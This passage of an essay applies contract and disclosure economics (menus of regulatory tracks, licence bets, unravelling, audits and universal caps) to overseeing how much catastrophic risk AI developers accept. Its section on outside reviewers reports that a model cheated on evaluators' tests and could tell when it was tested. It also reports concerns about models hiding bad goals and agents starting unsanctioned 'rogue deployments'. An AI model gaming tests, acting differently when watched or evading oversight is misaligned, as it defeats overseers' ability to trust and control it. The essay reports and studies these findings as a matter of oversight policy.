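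In the Laffont and Rochet model, as Armstrong and Sappington describe it, the hidden trait is still the firm's ability to keep costs down. In *Screening Risk-Averse Agents Under Moral Hazard*, Jullien, Salanié and Salanié (2001) make risk aversion itself the hidden trait. Their agent earns W if a project succeeds and W − Δ if it fails, and can make failure less likely through unobserved effort. Under fairly mild conditions, more risk-averse agents need more compensation for a rise in Δ, so they choose contracts with a smaller Δ. An observer can then use those choices to rank agents by risk aversion, but not by how safely they behave. A more risk-averse agent may work harder to avoid failure at a given Δ, but it has also chosen a contract under which it loses less if the project fails. In some cases, the best menu gives more and less risk-averse agents the same contract.

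This is a problem for an overseer that wants to infer a developer's risk tolerance from its attitude to penalties. Suppose one track carries an $8bn penalty after a catastrophe and the other a flat charge of $0.2bn. In the running example, the cautious firm's expected penalty is $0.02bn and the bold firm's is $0.22bn, so the cautious firm chooses the penalty track and the bold firm chooses the flat charge. But a firm that releases as rarely as the cautious one, with $8.5bn of wealth and a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, would pay up to about $0.33bn to avoid a 0.25% chance of losing $8bn. It would therefore choose the flat charge, and the overseer would mistake it for a bold firm.

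### Two tracks for AI developers

The Harvard economist Roland Fryer applied this way of thinking to AI policy in *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a March 2026 Wall Street Journal article. He argues that regulators often cannot observe a developer's true costs, motives or daily conduct, and that developers know this and act strategically. He also thinks badly designed rules do harm. Companies he works with have abandoned hiring algorithms that chose on merit better than people did, because the legal risks outweighed the benefits.

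An online commentator's summary of the article describes Fryer's remedy as a menu of regulatory tracks and gives an example with two. A developer could either give a certified auditor full transparency in return for lighter compliance, or keep its secrets and face strict liability, with penalties set to match the harm to society. The commentator does not say which details are Fryer's, so it is safest to credit Fryer with the diagnosis and the general idea of a menu, and the commentator with the terms of the two tracks.

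The liability track might change what a developer does more than it reveals about the developer. If liability made a catastrophe cost the bold firm $100bn instead of $10bn, and the firm had that much to lose, its risk tolerance would fall to 1% and it would hold back the same models as the cautious firm.

A simpler menu has two tracks. Track A costs $0.1bn in compliance for each new model, and the overseer withdraws any model found to have more than a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. Track B costs $0.3bn per model, mostly for closer inspection, and has no withdrawal rule. Each firm must choose a track before it tests the model.

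| | Cautious firm | Bold firm |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain from a new model with no regulation | $0.25bn | $0.725bn |
| Cost of Track A | $0.1bn | $0.35bn |
| Cost of Track B | $0.3bn | $0.3bn |
| Average gain on Track A | $0.15bn | $0.375bn |
| Average gain on Track B | −$0.05bn | $0.425bn |

Under Track A, the bold firm would pay $0.1bn for compliance and lose an average of $0.25bn by not releasing models it would otherwise have released, for a total of $0.35bn. It therefore chooses Track B, while the cautious firm chooses Track A.

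To work like this, a menu has to meet two kinds of condition. U_c(A) is the cautious firm's average gain on Track A, U_b(B) is the bold firm's on Track B, and so on. The *participation constraints* are U_c(A) ≥ 0 and U_b(B) ≥ 0, so each firm does at least as well on its own track as it would by giving up on the model. The *incentive constraints* are U_c(A) ≥ U_c(B) and U_b(B) ≥ U_b(A), so neither firm would do better on the other's track. The numbers in the table satisfy all four constraints.

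The menu doesn't by itself make the bold firm safer. That firm still releases its 5% models, so its chance of catastrophe with each new model stays at 2.75% unless Track B's inspections lower it. An overseer that can enforce the 2% rule could also consider imposing it on every firm.

The menu also limits how strictly the overseer can treat the bold firm. If the overseer could see each firm's type, it could impose up to $0.725bn of inspection on the bold firm before the firm gave up on its model. Because it can't see types, any burden above $0.35bn would drive the bold firm to Track A. The bold firm therefore earns an information rent, even though it is the firm the overseer trusts least. In Baron and Myerson's model, that rent goes to the efficient firm. The overseer could raise the limit to $0.5bn by making Track A cost $0.25bn, but then the cautious firm, like the low-risk insurance customers,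 would bear the cost of keeping the other type out, and would lose everything it expects to earn.

The bold firm must also believe that the overseer will keep to the terms, because it prefers Track B by only $0.05bn. If it expected the overseer to treat its choice as an admission and later add more than $0.05bn of burdens, it would choose Track A and hide its risk tolerance. Armstrong and Sappington list the regulator's ability to commit to long-term policies among the main influences on the best policy.

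The timing of the choice also matters. If firms could choose a track for each model after testing it, both firms would put their 0.5% models on Track A, and the bold firm would use Track B only for its 5% models. A firm on Track A would then be as likely to be bold as cautious. Rothschild and Stiglitz similarly had to assume that each customer buys only one insurance policy, an assumption they call objectionable.

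### Making developers bet on their models

In the two-track menu, the overseer has to guess how much each rule costs each firm. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism that relies more on test results. It is meant for a regulator that can test a model but cannot look inside it, and that knows less than the provider about how the model will perform.

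The provider pays an entry fee, C, and then picks a licence from a menu. Each licence sets a payout for every possible test result, in the form of a share of the market, up to a maximum of R. The regulator then tests the model, and the provider receives the payout its licence sets for the results.

The regulator has to write the menu to meet two conditions. A provider whose model fails the legal requirement must expect to get back no more than C from any licence, so it gains nothing by entering. A provider whose model meets the requirement must expect to get back more than C from at least one licence. Providers with failing models then stay away, and the rest take part.

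For example, suppose the law requires a model to pass more than 90% of safety tests, the fee is 15 and the maximum payout is 250. (The fee and maximum come from an experiment by Singh and colleagues, but the tests are invented.) A risk-neutral provider makes an all-or-nothing bet. With 27 tests, it might choose a licence that pays 250 if the model passes all of them and nothing otherwise.

| Share of tests the model passes | Chance of passing all 27 | Average payout | Worth the fee of 15? |
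|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25% | 63 | Yes |
| 90% | 5.8% | 14.5 | No |
| 85% | 1.2% | 3 | No |

A risk-averse provider with logarithmic utility would never choose this licence, because it cannot accept any chance of ending up with nothing. If the provider's model passes 95% of tests, its best licence starts at 15, rises by 5.6% with each pass and halves with each failure. These steps reflect how much more or less likely each result is from this model than from one that passes 90% of tests and so only just fails the requirement. A pass is 95/90 times as likely, and a failure is half as likely. The licence typically grows by about 1.7% per test, so it takes around 170 tests to reach the maximum. With a model that passes only 85% of tests, the same licence would typically shrink by more than 5% per test.

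Singh and colleagues tried the mechanism on two image classifiers that had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water. The regulator wanted to prevent classifiers from relying on the background, which one tended to do more than the other. After 300 calibration samples, the better classifier's licence grew to the maximum of 250, while the other's never recovered the fee of 15. Almost all of the difference came from hard pictures, such as a waterbird on land.

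The mechanism can enforce a requirement only if providers cannot mix bad models to produce one that looks good. Suppose each test has three possible results, and the regulator bans three models whose results split 35/35/30, 35/30/35 and 30/35/35 percent. A provider that switches evenly among them produces a third of each result, which matches none of the banned patterns. In a simulation, a regulator that checked only for those three patterns gave this provider a licence. The regulator therefore has to ban every mixture of banned models too. A set of probability distributions that contains every mixture of its members, as well as its own boundary, is called a *credal set*. Singh and colleagues prove that such a mechanism can exclude every bad model and admit every good one only if the banned patterns form a credal set.

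However, the hidden type in this mechanism is the quality of the model, not the firm's risk tolerance. If the requirement in the running example were a risk below 2%, both firms would enter with a 0.5% model and stay away with a 5% model, so the overseer would learn about the model but not about which firm built it. A hedged bet might indicate that a provider is risk-averse, but Singh and colleagues expect providers to hedge because they are unsure how good their models are, and an overseer cannot tell which reason applies. Both firms in the example are risk-neutral, so they would bet in the same way.

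The tests also have to measure catastrophic risk indirectly, because catastrophes are too rare and too harmful to sample. A test suite could show that a model refuses to help with weapons 95% of the time, but someone would still have to judge whether that implies a 0.5% or a 5% chance of catastrophe.

### Uncertain firms, hidden actions and small numbers

A firm may not know its own type. Its leaders might sincerely expect to hold back a 5% model, then release it once they see how much money they could make. Suppose a firm thinks it has a 60% chance of turning out bold. It expects the rule on Track A to cost it 0.6 × $0.25bn, or $0.15bn, which is less than the extra $0.2bn it would pay on Track B. It takes Track A, and would do so unless it thought the chance was above 80%. The overseer learns what the firm believes about itself, which may be wrong. If the firm is wrong, the 2% rule still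 protects the public, because the overseer withdraws the dangerous model if it discovers the risk.

Betting handles honest mistakes about a model in a similar way. A risk-neutral provider that thinks its model passes 95% of tests, when it passes only 85%, will pay the fee and enter. But it has only a 1.2% chance of winning the all-or-nothing bet, and otherwise it loses its stake. Firms would also learn from such losses, though a firm gambling with other people's money might not mind them.

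Hidden actions are more damaging to the two tracks. The overseer withdraws only models that it or the firm finds to be above 2%, so a bold firm on Track A has good reason not to look hard. If testing catches a 5% model with probability d, Track A costs the bold firm $0.1bn + d × $0.25bn. The bold firm will stay on Track B only if that cost is at least $0.3bn, so d must be at least 0.8, the same figure as for the promise in the case for costly signals. Gottlieb and Moreira (2011), in *Simultaneous Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, find that when types and effort are both hidden, the best contracts pool many types. All the agents least likely to succeed get the same fixed payment, and if agents are risk-neutral, a group in the middle also shares a single contract.

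A menu has one advantage over a promise here, because the overseer can adjust the cost difference between the tracks. If testing catches only half of the 5% models, Track A costs the bold firm $0.225bn. The overseer can still separate the firms by cutting the cost of Track B from $0.3bn to $0.22bn. It then gives up $0.08bn of scrutiny of the bold firm to find out which firm is bold.

The two-track menu works only if the overseer gets the difference right, which takes good estimates of what a release is worth and how often dangerous models turn up. An AI overseer is unlikely to have the data for these estimates. An insurer can revise its policies after watching thousands of customers, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models. The bold firm switches to Track A if a release earns less than $0.9bn rather than the assumed $1bn, or if fewer than 40% of new models, rather than the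 assumed half, carry a 5% risk.

Real developers will also have more than two levels of risk tolerance. If tolerances vary continuously, then with the original costs, every firm with a tolerance below about 8.3% takes Track A, including firms that would willingly release a model with a 5% risk if nobody stopped them. The overseer therefore learns only whether a firm's tolerance is above or below that threshold. More tracks would narrow the range, but each would need its own calibration.

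Guo and Shmaya (2025) study a regulator that has no reliable estimate of how common each type of firm is and wants a policy that works fairly well in all circumstances. A similar approach to the two tracks favours a small difference in cost between them. If Track B cost $0.2bn instead of $0.3bn, the menu would still separate the cautious firm from the bold one if a release were worth as little as $0.7bn, or if tests caught only 40% of dangerous models. The dividing line would also move from 8.3% to about 6.3%, closer to the 5% that the overseer cares about. But some difference must remain. If testing wrongly flagged one safe model in ten, Track A would cost the cautious firm $0.125bn instead of $0.1bn, and the firm would stay on it only if Track B cost more than that.

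Even a well-calibrated menu would not make catastrophes insurable the way car accidents are. Rothschild and Stiglitz limit their model to risks that an insurer can spread over many customers, which they say excludes nuclear war. An overseer that puts one bold firm on the wrong track may have no chance to correct the mistake, whereas a car insurer that misjudges a few drivers can recover the loss from the others.

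## The case for published statements that outsiders can check

A menu of tracks works only if the overseer sets the right terms for each track. Supporters of disclosure would rather have each firm state how much risk it accepts and let outsiders check that statement. How much checking is needed depends on how closely the firm's goals match the overseer's.

### When a firm's word is enough

In the running example, the overseer learned nothing from unchecked statements because both firms wanted light oversight. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed how much such statements can convey when the two sides disagree only a little.

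Here is their standard example, restated for AI. Each firm has a level of caution between 0 and 1, and every level is equally likely. The overseer wants to give each firm leniency equal to its caution, so a firm at 0.7 should get 0.7. Each firm wants 0.1 more than that. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the leniency the firm gets and the leniency that side wants it to get.

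If firms reported a number, each would overstate it by 0.1, the overseer would learn to subtract 0.1, and firms would then overstate it by more. But a system with two vague messages can be stable. Firms below 0.3 say "bold", and the overseer estimates them at 0.15, the average for that group. Firms above 0.3 say "cautious", and the overseer estimates them at 0.65. A firm at 0.2 wants an estimate of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it says "bold". A firm at exactly 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the two messages.

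With a bias of b, the dividing line between two messages is at 0.5 − 2b. A smaller bias allows finer distinctions, and when b is 0.05, firms can sustain three messages. The dividing line reaches zero when b is 0.25, and at that bias or higher, a firm's messages convey no information.

This works because no firm in the model wants unlimited leniency. The firms in the running example do, but they might not if oversight also benefited them. Suppose strict oversight still costs a firm $0.2bn more than light oversight, but the inspectors find and fix flaws that account for 75% of each model's risk. The fixes are worth about $0.19bn to the cautious firm (75% × 0.25% × $100bn), which still shelves its models with a 5% risk because the fixes only lower that risk to 1.25%. The same fixes are worth about $0.21bn to the bold firm (75% × 2.75% × $10bn).

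The bold firm now prefers strict oversight and the cautious firm prefers light oversight, so both tell the truth when the overseer asks. This happens only if inspectors remove between 73% and 80% of the risk. Below that range, both firms would want light oversight, and above it, both would want strict oversight. An overseer that relies on a firm's word therefore needs to know the firm's interests very precisely.

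### Evidence that a firm can withhold but not fake

*Verifiable disclosure* requires less agreement between the two sides. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) study sellers who can withhold information about a product but cannot lie about it. Buyers reason that a seller with good news would share it, so they take silence as bad news.

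A third firm, with a risk tolerance of 5%, joins the two in the running example. All three are equally common, and each has proof of its tolerance. The overseer imposes a burden of $0.02bn for each percentage point of tolerance it expects a firm to have.

If nobody shows any proof, the overseer expects the average tolerance, 5.3%, and each firm bears a burden of about $0.107bn. The 1% firm shows its proof because doing so cuts its burden to $0.02bn. The average among the silent firms is then 7.5%, which means a burden of $0.15bn, so the 5% firm shows its proof to reduce its own burden to $0.1bn. Only the 10% firm is still silent, so the overseer can infer its tolerance. Economists call this process *unravelling*, and it reveals every firm's tolerance without the overseer forcing any firm to disclose it.

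Unravelling can stop early if proof is expensive. A developer might have to pay for verification or reveal something that helps its competitors. If proof costs $0.06bn and only the 1% firm provides it, the 5% firm bears $0.15bn by staying silent and would bear $0.16bn by disclosing, including the cost of proof. It therefore stays silent, and the overseer cannot tell it from the 10% firm.

But cost does not always have this effect, as Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) point out in *Random Disclosure Costs*. With the same $0.06bn cost, there is a second equilibrium in which the overseer takes silence to mean 10%. Silence then costs $0.2bn, so the 5% firm discloses. To choose between such equilibria, Bertomeu and colleagues let the silent party propose a reasonable interpretation of its silence. This selects the equilibrium with the most favourable interpretation of silence, in which the 5% firm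 stays silent.

They also find that disclosure can unravel completely, despite the cost, when very bad outcomes are common enough. If a firm that would tolerate 30% replaces the 10% firm, the average tolerance of the two silent firms rises to 17.5%, and a silent firm bears $0.35bn. The 5% firm would pay $0.06bn to avoid that, whatever the overseer believed about the others. A very reckless competitor can therefore make moderately bold firms more willing to disclose.

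Another obstacle is that some firms may have no proof. Suppose half the firms of each type never kept the necessary records, and the overseer cannot tell which. The 1% and 5% firms that have proof still show it. The silent group contains all the 10% firms and half of the 1% and 5% firms, with an average tolerance of 6.5%. A 10% firm's burden falls from $0.2bn to $0.13bn, because the overseer cannot distinguish it from a careful firm without records. A 1% firm without records also bears $0.13bn, more than six times what it would bear with proof.

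Bertomeu and colleagues combine both obstacles in one model by treating a lack of evidence as an infinitely high cost of disclosure. Only the firm knows its own cost. They tested the model on managers' earnings forecasts and found many forecasts of bad news, which a model with one fixed cost for all firms would rule out. The data fit better if the cost varies a good deal between firms. An AI developer that says little may therefore have a high tolerance for risk, or it may just have more secrets to protect than its competitors.

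### What could prove an attitude

The seller in these models holds something definite, such as a laboratory's report on a product, but a risk tolerance is a disposition that no single document contains. The closest thing to proof is a record of the developer's past release decisions and the risk estimates it made before each one. If a developer released an AI model that it thought carried a 0.5% risk and shelved another at 5%, its tolerance at the time was somewhere between those figures.

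Such a record needs both halves. Dario Amodei has cited Anthropic's delay in releasing its Mythos-class models as evidence of the company's caution. In a reply to a critic, reproduced in full in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he says Anthropic had these models in February 2026 and made them generally available in June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He thinks the company probably gave up a significant part of its several-month lead.

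Outsiders can confirm the dates, but to infer Anthropic's risk tolerance they would also need to know how much risk the company thought a general release carried in February and how much it accepted in June. Without those estimates, the delay shows only that Anthropic's limit was below the February risk.

A firm could also choose which decisions to show. A firm as bold as the one in the example might have cancelled a 5% model for commercial reasons and kept a memo that mentions safety. An overseer would need the complete list of models the firm built, which regulators currently have no independent way to obtain.

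Internal thresholds are easier to verify. An auditor can confirm that a limit existed on a certain date, before the firm saw its test results, and that senior staff had approved it. This record of what the firm decided internally is better evidence than what it told the public, but it doesn't show whether the firm would keep to the limit when a lot of money was at stake.

Board minutes could help with that, because they may record who objected to a release and what happened to the objection. But they are good evidence only while the people writing them don't expect an overseer to read them. Once overseers are more lenient with companies whose minutes sound cautious, company secretaries will write cautious minutes. It is harder for a company to script what its staff say, particularly when many of them are interviewed in private. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous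 capabilities and behaviour, has proposed that developers let outside assessors interview their employees privately, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

### Audits and fines

When a firm has no conclusive proof, the overseer can accept its statement and punish it if the statement turns out to be false. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) studied a lender who must pay for an audit to learn how a borrower's project went. The best arrangement is usually a fixed repayment, with an audit only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay. An overseer of AI developers could likewise audit only firms that claim to be cautious, since a firm has no reason to claim falsely that it is bold.

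Because overseers won't audit every report, the fine for a false one must be larger than the firm's gain from it. If a firm gains G from a false report and the overseer catches it with probability d, the firm can't expect to profit from lying as long as the fine is at least G / d. In the running example, a false claim of caution gains the bold firm $0.2bn, so the fine must be at least $2bn if the overseer catches one false claim in ten, or $0.4bn if it catches half. For comparison, the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1m per violation.

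In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) added a reason for firms to report their own violations. Suppose a developer has released a model whose risk exceeds its stated limit, and it faces a one-in-ten chance of a $2bn fine, an expected loss of $0.2bn. If the overseer charges $0.19bn to any firm that confesses, the developer does slightly better by confessing. Breaking the limit is still almost as expensive as before, so the rule deters nearly as well, and the overseer can spend its time investigating the firms that stayed silent. A developer that dislikes risk has a further reason to confess, since it replaces an uncertain fine with a certain payment.

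However, auditors make mistakes, and some honest firms would be fined as a result. If audits led to fines for 5% of the honest firms that claim to be cautious and 10% of the dishonest ones, the cautious firm would expect to pay $0.1bn in fines, which is half of what it gains from light oversight.

Such mistakes are likely when the statement concerns an attitude. An auditor can check a company's revenue against its bank records, but the claim "we would never release a model with more than a 1% risk" is about what a firm would do. The record contradicts the claim only after the firm releases a model whose risk it estimated at more than 1%. A firm that would accept a higher risk can make the claim falsely and still pass every audit if all its models so far have come out at 0.5%. Even after a release at 5%, the auditor has to show that the firm knew the risk was 5%, and the firm produced most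 of the evidence about what it knew.

### What the law asks developers to report

The European Union asks the most detailed questions about acceptable risk. Developers can voluntarily follow its Code of Practice to comply with the AI Act, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that applies to the most advanced models. The experts who drafted this chapter assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

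A developer that signs must describe and justify how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. For the main dangers, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and it may also add estimates of risk. It must leave a safety margin in case, for example, tests fail to bring out a model's full abilities or users get around safeguards. It may go ahead with a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable.

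Before release, the developer also has to write a report for the EU's AI Office. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, what foreseeable conditions would make that explanation no longer hold, and how the developer reached its decision, including whether anyone outside influenced it. To help the Office check the test results, the developer must attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the Office asks. The Office receives the report without redactions unless national security law requires them, but the public may see only a summary.

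This is close to the record of decisions that would reveal a tolerance. Firms also have much less reason to resist private reporting, since competitors never see the document. But the Code lets each developer choose the acceptable level of risk and describe the risk with a word such as "moderate". The cautious and bold firms in the example could both write that they release models only when the risk is moderate or lower, even if the cautious firm means 1% and the bold firm means 10%. To detect this difference, the Office would have to compare what several companies released under the same word.

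California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they use their assessments when deciding on a release. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of damage, in a single incident. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment and state how far outside evaluators took part.

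SB 53 also attaches legal consequences to some statements that would otherwise carry none. A large developer has to follow its own framework, and no developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. The law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but optimistic estimate is probably legal. Developers may black out trade secrets if they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

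New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, imposes much the same duties starting in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would also have prohibited the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments dropped that rule. Neither state now sets a maximum risk or requires a developer to state one as a probability, so a firm can comply fully without revealing its tolerance.

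### What outside reviewers have found

Outside reviewers have so far worked mostly by invitation, and METR has done the most public work of this kind. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment from developers, although they give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

METR's reviews of Anthropic began with a pilot. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts from Anthropic.

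The next round shows in more detail what a reviewer can catch. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6, a model released that February. Anthropic's report relied partly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had first said this was likely or already possible, then changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

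In this review, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it was less satisfied with the reasoning. Opus 4.6 had cheated on some of METR's tests, and METR suspected that the model could often tell when it was being tested, so a clean result might be weak evidence. METR was also uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's assessment. It admitted that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

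METR (2026) reached a similar verdict in a later review of a different danger, that AI could take over research and development. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic had also counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. In both cases, the reviewers accepted the developer's conclusion largely because of evidence from outside its report.

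Redactions mattered little at this stage. Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of the sabotage report, mostly to protect intellectual property. METR read all five and thought that publishing them would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk. Anthropic could also veto METR's review, but it allowed publication after METR reworded one minor criticism that would have revealed too much about how Anthropic had trained the model.

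METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended the checking to four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text, and to private information about how it used and monitored them. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not yet make it hard to shut down.

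The companies had no right to approve the report, but any of them could have left the project silently before agreeing to the release of its private information. In disclosure theory, this is a serious weakness, because unravelling depends on outsiders noticing who has kept quiet. A company that disliked its results and left silently would have looked like one that METR had never approached. All four companies stayed, so the option did no visible harm this time.

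METR also disclosed that it had made other compromises because its work depends on good relations with developers. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions. But an overseer that wants to know which companies tolerate more risk needs those comparisons more than anything the report contains.

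In August 2026, Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment (AI acting against its developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", the Japanese technology site ITmedia (2026) reported. The rating covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model Anthropic was using internally. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could again have vetoed or cut the review, but did neither.

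Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Unlike the earlier redactions, these removed information that would have changed a careful reader's mind.

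That autumn, Anthropic agreed to much deeper access. CNA reported in October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings but can still make narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers still need approval to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own reviewers.

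METR used its deeper access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL, METR also said that the public version of the August report understated how much research was accelerating.

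Readers could not check this themselves. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Helping others go faster could harm the public as well as the firm, since faster progress elsewhere could increase the danger. An overseer therefore cannot treat these redactions as a sign of boldness, as it would in the simple version of unravelling. Showing the evidence to a trusted reviewer is a reasonable compromise, provided the reviewer can say publicly which conclusion the missing evidence supports.

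### Estimates and tolerances

Nearly all of this checking concerns the size of the risk, rather than how much risk the developer would accept. In its March review, METR graded each of Anthropic's main claims on whether the company had given enough information, whether its reasoning was sound and whether METR agreed. A developer could get top marks on all three and still be willing to release a model with a 10% chance of catastrophe. If both firms in the running example had a model with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, each could publish an honest estimate, and a reviewer would confirm the bold firm's as readily as the cautious firm's.

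An overseer can still infer a firm's risk tolerance from confirmed estimates of the risk its models carry. Suppose the overseer sees the estimate for every model the firm releases, but never sees the models it shelves. Every model that a cautious firm releases carries a 0.5% risk, but only half of a bold firm's releases do. If the overseer starts out 50% confident that the firm is cautious, one release at 0.5% raises that confidence to 67%, which is enough for light oversight. Three in a row raise it to 89%, while a single release at 5% proves that the firm is bold. When the overseer could see only whether a catastrophe happened, it took sixteen models to reach 60%.

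This is probably the best argument for checking developers' statements, but it depends on how good the reviewers are. A bold firm would prefer to report a 0.5% risk for every model. One confirmed estimate would leave the overseer at least 60% sure that a firm is cautious only if reviewers would catch at least two thirds of the models with a 5% risk that a bold firm passes off as safe. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if it existed.

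The number of confirmed releases the overseer needs also depends on how often dangerous models turn up. If only one new model in ten carried a 5% risk, instead of one in two, the overseer would need four to reach 60%. Each of METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 found the risk low or very low. A bold developer would have released those models as readily as a cautious one, so the reviews are better evidence about Anthropic's models than about its risk tolerance.

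Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" and kept using the unreleased model internally, so it tolerates at least a "low" risk from that kind of use, whatever it means by the word. If it attached a probability to "low", outsiders would have a lower bound on its risk tolerance. If it shelved a model and reviewers confirmed its estimate of that model's risk, outsiders would also have an upper bound.

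The disagreement over the early warning threshold comes closest to testing willingness, because it concerns whether Anthropic applied its own limit. But that limit had changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes since the previous report. An auditor can confirm which threshold applied on a given day and whether the evidence had reached it. To learn about the company's risk tolerance, the auditor would also need to know why Anthropic changed the threshold, and whether it would have done so if the old one had not been about to constrain it.

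## The case for deciding releases without knowing the firm's tolerance

If an overseer can confirm how dangerous a model is, it may not need to know how much danger the developer would accept. It could set one limit and hold every model to it.

In the two-track menu, only the cautious firm volunteered for the rule against releasing models with more than a 2% chance of catastrophe, and it would have held those models back anyway. An overseer that can enforce this rule on volunteers can also enforce it on everyone. The bold firm would then have to shelve its 5% models, which would cost it an average of $0.25bn per new model. Its chance of causing a catastrophe with each new model would fall from 2.75% to 0.25%, the same as the cautious firm's, so the difference between their tolerances would no longer affect anyone else.

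A universal cap also avoids most of the work of finding out which firms are bold. The overseer doesn't have to reward honest firms or work out how much each type of firm loses under each rule, and it doesn't matter if a firm's new leaders are more reckless than the old ones. The overseer still needs to know what a release is worth to society and what a catastrophe would cost. If those figures are $1bn and $100bn, the right limit is 1%. But any limit between 0.5% and 5% leads to the same releases in the example, so a rough estimate is enough.

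### When developers' beliefs are hidden

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, prove a version of this argument for a regulator that cannot see what developers believe. In their model, a developer sells an AI product to some or all of N households. Each user gains u from the product, minus an expected harm i to themselves, and the developer charges the full difference, u − i. Each user also causes harm to every household. Only the developer knows its own estimate of this harm, E_d, which is no higher than society's estimate, E_s. Neither side changes its estimate when it learns that the other disagrees.

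An unregulated developer releases the product if u − i ≥ χ × E_d, where χ is 1 if the developer suffers the harm as a household does and 0 if it doesn't. Society would want a release only if u − i ≥ (N + χ) × E_s. The developer is therefore too willing to release, because it underestimates the harm and ignores the part that falls on others.

Either side can also begin with a trial on a limited number of users. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the product is, but it exposes more people.

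In the running example, suppose nobody can tell whether a new model's risk is 0.5% or 5% until people have used it, and the overseer thinks the two are equally likely. Releasing it to everyone at once would carry an average risk of 2.75%, so society would gain $1bn and expect to lose $2.75bn. A trial on a share s of users brings that share of the revenue and the risk, and reveals the true risk with probability √s. If the risk turns out to be 0.5%, a full release is worth $0.5bn to society. If it turns out to be 5%, or the trial reveals nothing, the developer should not release the model more widely. The best trial covers about 0.5% of users, the share that maximises √s × $0.25bn − s × $1.75bn.

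Two hypothetical developers bear none of the harm unless the overseer makes them pay. One agrees with the overseer about the odds, while the other is optimistic and thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is only 0.5%.

| Policy | Developer that agrees with the overseer | Optimistic developer |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | Releases to everyone | Releases to everyone |
| Tax on realised harm | Trial on 0.5% of users | Releases to everyone |
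| Tax on the harm the overseer expects | Trial on 0.5% | Trial on 1.7% |
| The same tax, raised to offset optimism | Trial on 0.16% | Trial on 0.5% |
| Two-stage rule | Trial on 0.5% | Trial on 0.5% |

The tax on realised harm charges a developer $100bn after a catastrophe. It works perfectly if everyone has the same beliefs, but an optimistic developer that expects to pay only $0.95bn will go ahead with a release that earns $1bn.

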